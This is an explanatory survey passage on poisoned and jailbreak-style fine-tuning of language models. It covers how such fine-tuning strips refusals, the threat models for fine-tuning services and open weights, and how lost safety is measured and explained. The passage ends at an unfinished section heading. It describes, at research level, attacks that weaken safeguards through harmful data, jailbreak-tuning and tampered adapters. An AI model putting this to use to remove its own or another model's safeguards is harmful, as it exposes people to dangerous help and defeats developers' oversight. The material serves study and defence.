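# Jailbreak-style poisoned fine-tuning data: how it weakens refusals, carries between models, and is detected and countered

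## Fine-tuning, refusals and poisoned data

Given a passage, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model for tutoring, programming help or processing their own forms. It can also weaken the model's refusals, which are its trained responses to harmful requests.

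Poisoned data are examples that someone places in a dataset to cause behaviour the model's developer does not want. Harmful fine-tuning is a broader term for any fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards, whether an attacker does it deliberately or a school does it by accident while training a homework helper.

### Where refusals enter training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and produces a base model that continues text fluently but has not been trained in how to treat users. That training comes in post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning follows, rewarding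 good outputs and penalising bad ones according to human preferences or an automatic check. Models mostly learn to refuse during post-training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as ways to curb harmful outputs, and warns that attackers can later target both.

Few developers publish their recipes in enough detail to show how much of this training concerns safety. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open model family, Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that three safety datasets supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, or roughly 4%. The next stage, preference tuning, shows the model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts in that stage concerned safety.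 The final reinforcement-learning stage used mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the Olmo 3 models after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The other 61% were not all refusals, since this measure also counts a rambling non-answer as safe. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the unsafe rate to 3.0% for the Instruct version, which answers directly, and to 8.9% for Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Preference tuning then raised the rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, leaving the finished models at 3.9% and 7.6%. The developers' own safety average for Think rose at every stage, so the two sets of tests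 gave opposite results for preference tuning. They still leave little doubt about the large initial drop, which came from supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training that a customer or hobbyist can apply afterwards.

### The loss and a single update

Each training example has a context $x$, made up of any standing instructions and the user's message, and a target response, which is a sequence of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training objective in terms of the probability of the whole response. That probability is a product, one factor per token, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For one example the loss is

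$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities it gives. Each target token adds the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6.

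In one update, the software takes a handful of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This makes the target tokens a little more probable in their contexts. Tokens to which the model assigned a low probability generally change the weights more than those it already rated likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every conversation, an update made for one context can shift the answers in others.

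This loss measures only how well the model fits the responses it is given. Refusals and harmful answers enter the sum in the same way. No term rewards the model for keeping what it learned earlier, though some defences add one.

Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The added matrices form a compact adapter that people can share separately from the model.

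### Changing the input and changing the model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It requires only the ability to send the model messages, which NIST calls query access. It does not change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model, and a provider who learns the wording can watch for it.

Poisoned fine-tuning changes the model's weights. NIST lists it under different attacker capabilities: control of some of the training data, or control of the model through a fine-tuning service or downloaded weights. The effect persists across conversations, and a plainly worded harmful request may then succeed. Earlier safety tests also become out of date because they were run on a model with different weights.

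Jailbreak-tuning is harmful fine-tuning whose training examples contain jailbreaks, so a technique that used to work only as an input becomes part of what the model has learned. The damage may not show on every input. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a general drift in safety from behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition, and notes that one attack can produce both. A tester who sends ordinary harmful requests has a fair chance of noticing the drift but may miss the conditional behaviour completely.

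### Who has access, and what the defender can do

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a dataset, and the provider trains its own model on it and hosts the result. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that the customer controls only the data. The provider can filter or alter the data, chooses the training algorithm and its settings, and runs the finished model on its own servers, where it handles the requests and answers. Huang and colleagues think customers more often upload harmful data by accident, having failed to clean it, than on purpose.

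Defenders cannot easily use this strong advantage in practice, because repeating the full safety training after every customer's job costs too much, as Huang and colleagues point out, and may undo the customisation the customer paid for. Ordinary quality checks do not help much either. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, on a text-classification task with harmful examples mixed in, harmful answers rose while accuracy on the task barely changed. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) includes this in its account of a successful attack, in which the customer's task still works and so hides the loss of safety.

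Researchers disagree about how much this defender can see. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* assumes that the provider acts only before customer data arrives and never inspects it. Real providers can inspect uploads, although Qi and colleagues note that this raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns for customers. A defence that works under the stricter assumption is also useful to providers with more access, but providers that have promised not to read uploads can't use a defence that depends on reading them.

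An outsider whose data enters someone else's training set has less control. This person may contribute to a crowdsourced collection, post to a community dataset or publish a web page that a developer later collects, and doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of how the developer will train it. Li and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the way organisations collect instruction data from crowds and open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet. Pre-training data comes from even more scattered sources.

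Here the defender is the developer, who controls the data, training code, weights and release timing but doesn't know which examples are bad. NIST says that finding them in a large corpus may be very difficult. Some partial measures take little effort. A dataset's publisher can post cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the files, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that the files haven't changed since. Developers can also keep contributed prompts but replace the responses, as the Olmo 3 team did for its chat and safety examples, using another model to write them. Since the loss above is computed only on the response, this stops outsiders from directly controlling the text the model is trained to produce. The prompts may still be poisoned, and the safety of the new responses depends on the model that wrote them.

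Attackers have the advantage when a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and alter its parameters. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes that whoever holds the weights controls the data, the objective, the training algorithm and the number of updates. The developer can defend the model only before release. Afterwards, the developer sees no training data or conversations, and the holder can easily switch off any filter around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall such a model once it is released.

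*A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as successful only if the altered model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. An attack fails if the model agrees to everything but writes gibberish. A developer can therefore defend a model in two ways, by making its refusals hard to remove or by making their removal ruin the model.

Some cases fit more than one of these situations. Li and colleagues treat the distribution of adapters as a separate route, in which someone publishes a tampered adapter and other people download it and merge it into their own models. Those users have all the files but took no part in the training. The survey also ranks defenders by what they can inspect, from most to least access: the full weights, the adapter alone, the probabilities of output tokens, or only the final text. Methods that need less access are easier to deploy but usually detect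 or repair less. A regulator or outside auditor who can only send messages to a model is at the bottom of that scale, even if the developer gives others more access.

### What researchers found in 2023

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that ten training examples were enough to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety tuning. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which the company has since moved to close, and paid less than $0.20. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

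Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, stresses that the fine-tuned models answered kinds of harmful request not found in the training examples. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had removed a general safeguard and exposed abilities the models already had. That is a reasonable inference, though outputs alone cannot show what changed inside the models.

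The second finding concerned people who fine-tune models with no bad intent. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the replies, and measured the share that got the worst grade.

| Model | Ordinary dataset | Worst-grade replies before | After |
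|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures for a single model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The damage was smaller than with deliberately harmful data, and most requests still did not get a reply with the worst harmfulness rating. But a business that fine-tuned its model only on unobjectionable data could still make it several times more likely to help with harm, and would have no particular reason to check.

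The policy brief's conclusion for regulation was that a fine-tuning service brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one. The experiments support this for the service as it stood in 2023, but they are weaker evidence about a provider that screens uploads well and tests every model before deploying it.

Both models are now old, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones. Li and colleagues saw the accidental effect again in their 2026 tests, finding that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. They also found that the effectiveness of attacks in general depends heavily on the model and does not rise or fall steadily with its size.

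Research on deliberate jailbreak-tuning since then covers three kinds of data. The first repeats fixed prompt text across the examples, so that the model learns to associate that wording with compliance. The second uses automated iterative prompting, in which software repeatedly revises a request based on a model's replies, a task people once did by hand. The third uses transfer from a surrogate model that can be studied freely, since what someone learns from it may also hold for a similar model that is harder to access.

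## Measuring how much safety a fine-tuned model has lost

The obvious way to compare the damage these kinds of data do is to send a model a list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and count the refusals. A short program can do the counting by searching each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". But the count overstates the damage when a model stops refusing without becoming any more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

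### Replies that neither refuse nor help

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of grading jailbreak tests on three open models. For jailbreaks that translate requests into less common languages, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attempts as successes, while a language model that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The team read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

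Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem, in which safety tests record a loss of ability as a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on harmless datasets, some of which call for answers of one letter or one word. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model answered most harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though they gave no useful help.

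The choice of measure may also affect whether longer training appears to make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) counted how many harmful requests a model fulfilled. The number rose or stayed high as training on ordinary data continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, an overlapping team at the National Research Council of Canada, measured safety mainly with Llama Guard. In their tests, safety generally worsened early in training and then recovered, and the two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. When Vishnubhotla's team applied both measures to the same fine-tuned models, the results did not agree. The two studies also used different models and datasets, so the choice of measure probably explains only part of the difference between their findings.

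### Attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which the tester obtains at least one reply that counts as harmful. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ replies to each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \le K} J(q_i, y_{it}),$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply on try $t$, and $J$ is 1 if the grader counts that reply as harmful and 0 otherwise. The grader may be a person, a word search or another language model. Because of the maximum, a single success in $K$ tries is enough.

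The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the number of tries, $K$. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, this rises from 1% for one try to about 60% for 90 tries, with no change in the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison that allowed one attack 392 replies per request and the other only one. They argue that the two resulting percentages measured different things and did not show which attack was better.

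The grader also makes errors. Suppose the true share of harmful replies is $\alpha$. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one reply per request, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and FPR is its false positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates still come out at 0.60 and 0.46, because the grader makes more false alarms on one model and misses more on the other. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so this bias can distort a before-and-after comparison even if the grader stays the same.

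### The StrongREJECT score

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a test to measure both whether a model is willing to help with a harmful request and whether its help is any good. It has 313 requests in six categories, all with answers that a grader can check. A language model reads each request and reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ for the two ratings, the score is

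$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A model can average 0.8 over many requests by answering all of them moderately well, so that average does not mean it answered 80% of them.

To check the StrongREJECT score, five people rated each of 1,361 replies. Compared with their median ratings, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. HarmBench, a classifier other researchers released at about the same time, did almost as well as StrongREJECT.

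An automatic grader can agree well with people on average and still misjudge difficult replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read replies to jailbreak attempts that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, and judged many of them harmless. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other automatic graders did little better than chance. Their accuracy on a typical test would be higher, because most replies there are plain refusals, which this selection left out. But testers who use an automatic grader to pick the most harmful of many replies will tend to pick harmless ones that it has misjudged.

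Convincing replies also score higher, even if they are wrong, so a fluent model that is bad at chemistry could do well. Testers need to measure a model's abilities separately to find out whether it has kept them.

### How TamperBench works

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) combined the two measurements and applied them to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most 8 billion parameters. Some were base models and others had been post-trained, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences against tampering.

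The team tested nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful examples: one changed all the weights, one used LoRA, one used examples in another language, and three were forms of jailbreak-tuning. A seventh altered the model's internal states as it ran, without changing its weights. The last two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, one changing all the weights and the other using LoRA, to imitate a developer who damages a model by accident.

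For each model and each type of fine-tuning, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The limit is relative, so a model that began at 59% could fall to about 53%.

The results for Qwen3-8B show why the limit on lost ability was needed. The model began with 59% accuracy. When the team fine-tuned all its weights on harmful data and picked the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score regardless of ability, accuracy fell to 18%. Guessing would get about 10%, since most questions offer ten choices. The altered model looked very dangerous by its StrongREJECT score, but it had lost most of the knowledge and reasoning that would make its help useful.

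However, the limit is only a rough check. The team used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so the score of a model near 59% has a standard error of about two percentage points. That is tolerable because the limit allows such a model to drop six points. But one of the defended models started at 18%, where the permitted drop is less than two points, about the size of the sampling error.

MMLU-Pro also tracks some abilities better than others. When tampering cut MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not track MMLU-Pro accuracy. A model that stays within the limit has probably kept its general usefulness, but anyone worried about biological misuse would want to test biology directly.

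### What TamperBench found

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

One jailbreak-tuning method produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Its lead was small, as the averages across models show.

| Fine-tuning on harmful data | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, highest-scoring method | 0.84 |
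| Plain harmful examples, all weights | 0.82 |
| Plain harmful examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, second method | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, third method | 0.76 |
| Harmful examples in another language | 0.76 |

Two of the three jailbreak-tuning methods did worse than plain harmful examples, so someone who has a model's weights gains little from jailbreak-tuning. A fine-tuning service, however, may screen its customers' data. Hossain and colleagues gave attackers no reason to disguise their data, so their ranking doesn't show which data would get past such a screen.

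Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised scores, with little loss of ability, in line with what Qi and colleagues saw in 2023. Harmful data raised them much more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless text and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of requests, and its replies averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these figures into the formula gives 0.85, which matches the model's total score. Its answers were close to the top of both scales, so the remaining refusals accounted for most of the gap between its score and 1.

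Small models can look safer than they are when judged only by their average harmfulness scores. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model scored lower because it wrote worse answers.

Post-training had no consistent effect on how well models withstood tampering. The post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended with lower scores than their base versions, partly because some refused more, while the instruction-tuned Llama models ended with higher scores than their base versions. At 8 billion parameters, the two Llama versions refused equally often, but the instruction-tuned one gave slightly better answers, perhaps because it had learned to follow instructions of any kind.

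These numbers also depend on the grader. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, graded the main results. When the team switched to a small open model trained to imitate such grades, the malicious average fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.76 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The differences between base and post-trained models stayed in the same direction. A threshold such as 0.74 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which grader was used.

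Hossain and colleagues then ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models.

| Larger model | Tampering | Score | Score of the 8B model in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful data, LoRA | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Harmful data, LoRA | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Jailbreak-tuning | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The larger model was no more resistant to attack in these tests. But the tests covered only two models, with at most two attacks on each, which is too few to establish that larger models are more vulnerable. A more capable model can also score higher just by writing better answers.

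### Random seeds and sampling

A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. The largest gap was between two versions of a small Llama model, which fulfilled 73% and 82% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the percentage well above the original model's in every case, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

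Ordinary training records don't show how much a model's safety varies between random seeds. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), the loss on held-out data had a standard deviation below 0.002 across seeds, but the attack success rate varied by up to 0.08 after ordinary fine-tuning and by as much as 0.675 with one of the methods meant to preserve good behaviour.

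Testing with a single random seed can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON by the harmfulness that remains after an attack. With the first seed, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON 27.5, so RepNoise looked better. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed close to 25.

Researchers can reduce this error by training more models, but doing so is expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates that when only one trained model is tested, the refusal rate for harmful requests worded to get around safeguards has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes three separately trained base models, and reducing it to 1 point takes twelve.

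Chance also affects the replies a model writes. Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses in choosing each token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable token, at least in principle. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Each reply was classed as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received different verdicts on different tries. Counting partial help as refusal cut the average share of such requests from 24.9% to 11.4%, which means that much of the variation came from borderline replies.

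For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the variation came from the grader, which occasionally gave different verdicts on identical text. Many of these errors cancel out when averaged over hundreds of requests. They matter more when a tester wants to know whether a model will refuse one particular request.

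The number of requests in the test also limits precision. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average StrongREJECT score to within about 0.05, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. Smaller tests are much less precise. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, two runs of the same set-up gave refusal rates of 20% and 40% after an attack, a difference of two replies.

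These errors are far too small to explain TamperBench's worst-case scores, which are above 0.74 on all 21 models. The consistent lead on 14 models suggests that the gap between 0.84 and 0.82 is also real, but a few changes of seed could alter the order on any one of them. Taking the highest of 40 trials also favours lucky runs, which raises all the scores somewhat.

Average scores can hide risk, because a user can keep asking until a model gives in. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests once each, without a jailbreak, none succeeded under the StrongREJECT criteria. With 100 tries per request, half the requests succeeded at least once. Some of those successes were probably grading errors, since more tries give the grader more chances to count a response as a success by mistake. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse, and even 100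 tries can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

Safety loss is also hard to measure in a hosted model, because an outside tester cannot tell from the replies whether the model itself stayed safe or a filter blocked its harmful answers. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, using the same kinds of harmless data, its measured harmfulness went down. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answered. OpenAI's customers care about the safety of the whole service, but the model's own safety would matter if the weights leaked.

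## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect what a model learned earlier, but it often weakens refusals much more than other abilities. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 everyday instructions and answers. The model's rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Both changes were larger in Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of unsafe replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4% and whose MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

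A good explanation must account for why fine-tuning weakens refusals before other behaviors and why even harmless data can weaken them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the opening words of a reply, the model's internal states and the geometry of its weights.

### The first few tokens

Refusals tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A reply that begins like this usually goes on to decline, because text with such an opening normally does. Even base models follow this pattern. When the team started base models' replies with a short refusal phrase, the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1–16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4%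 to 1.0–14.1% for Google's Gemma.

Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by changing how replies begin. Qi and colleagues call it shallow safety alignment when training changes the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its response.

To find out whether real models had learned this shortcut, they compared two chat models with the base models behind them, one token at a time. They gave both versions the same harmful request $x$ and the same ready-made harmful answer $y$. At each position $k$ in the answer, they calculated how far the two sets of predictions differed:

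$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions become more different. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model would.

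A made-up example shows why refusals are fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.001 and 0.9, so the answer has a probability of 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises the first number to 0.5, the answer becomes 500 times more likely, even though the second number hasn't changed.

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data, because people who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, there are few bad continuations left to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to a training signal that is strong on early tokens and fades on later ones. *Few Tokens,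 Big Leverage* (2026) focuses on particular tokens instead of positions. It ranks them by the gap in confidence between a chat model and its base model on harmful questions, and treats the top 50 as "safety tokens". The researchers chose the cutoff of 50, so the list does not establish how few tokens safety depends on.

This account fits how quickly harmful fine-tuning weakens refusals. A model that refuses harmful requests gives a low probability to the opening tokens of a harmful answer, so those tokens produce the largest gradients and therefore the largest weight changes. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the start of replies. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

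Harmless data can cause large early gradients for another reason. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with a cheerful stock phrase, while the responses in a dataset of database queries or summaries go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning makes large updates to remove the phrase, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates also affect how refusals begin. Ten updates on database queries raised the rate of harmful replies to 13.6%, and ten on dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 updates, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%.

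They also tested the idea by penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. In these runs, 4.6% of replies were harmful after training on harmful data, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. After training on dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4%. However, the penalised runs also started with smaller updates. For the summaries, smaller initial updates alone cut the rate to 3.8%, while the penalty alone left it at 23.1%. On harmful data, smaller initial updates alone made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that the first few tokens matter in harmful fine-tuning. For the summaries, it mostly shows that large updates at the start of training increase harmful replies, whichever tokens cause those updates.

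Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 chat to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer, which made it differ from its base model much further into the reply. After later fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, this version gave harmful replies 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the rates were still high, at 55.2% for this version and 88.9% for the original. Some of the benefit may come from the extra safety examples rather than from depth. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also extended the effect of safety training past the first few tokens by ordering the examples from easy to hard. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request before deciding whether to answer. The effect of its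 safety training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

### Refusal directions

A model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation, which every layer of the network updates. The activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how far the activation lies along the direction.

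To find a direction linked to refusal, researchers record activations for a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless ones $S$, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, review earlier work that described refusal in terms of one such direction. Other studies in their review traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, or attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons. If refusal depends on so few parts, a small change in the wrong place could do a lot of harm.

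The refusal direction differs between models, and even between versions of one model. Nguyen and colleagues taught three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating responses, by comparing better and worse responses, and by imitating responses that include reasoning about safety. Each method produced a different refusal direction. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked in the middle layers for the first two methods but built up gradually across the network for the reasoning method. They studied how training creates refusals, so their results don't show whether a more gradual signal would survive fine-tuning better.

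*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracks what happens to this structure during harmful fine-tuning. It treats refusal as a cone, meaning all the combinations of several directions with non-negative weights. As Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, its activations for harmful requests moved away from the original cone. The cone itself, recalculated during training, also drifted. The paper measures this drift as one minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions, which is 0 if the sets span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular. The drift rose steadily, along with the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

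Asif and Amiri have some evidence that movement along the refusal directions helps cause the rise in successful harmful requests, rather than just accompanying it. When they penalised this movement during fine-tuning, at most 2% of harmful requests succeeded on Llama in three tests, compared with 69% to 75% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to leave more of the structure in place. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The team asked whether these models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or still had it but refused less.

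The researchers trained probes for each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. Each probe is a simple classifier that scores an activation along one direction. The researchers read activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer, where the model computes its first word. At each point, they divided the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores, then took the ratio of the result to the original model's. A ratio of 1 means that the separation has not changed.

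| What the probe reads, and where | Refusals mostly kept | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harmfulness, just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Length of the request, just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact at the end of the request, even in a model that went on to answer 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, the model's representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and the requests that a model answered had moved furthest. Results from the length probe, which is unrelated to harm, show that fine-tuning disturbs representations at this point in general, but the harmfulness signal followed the loss of refusals much more closely.

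That close match is less surprising than it looks, because the probe just before the answer seems to pick up the model's inclination to refuse, which would naturally fall in a model that refuses less. In the original models, that probe also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests written to sound alarming, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1–6%. The study adds evidence about what survives fine-tuning, but on requests from unfamiliar sources, even the signal at the end of the request weakened somewhat. Models with weakened refusals kept 0.84 of the separation there and only 0.46 just before the answer.

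Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They think harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge of harm intact but breaks the "routing" that turns this knowledge into a refusal. In one test, copying the final-layer activation for the first word of the reply from a safe model into its damaged version restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But a model picks its next token from the final-layer activation alone, so copying it would restore the preference almost wherever the damage had occurred.

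Starting a damaged model's replies with a refusal phrase cut unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in one case and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This is weak evidence that the model's safety training survived, because it also works on base models that never had safety training. The probes are better evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the distinction in place.

### The curvature account

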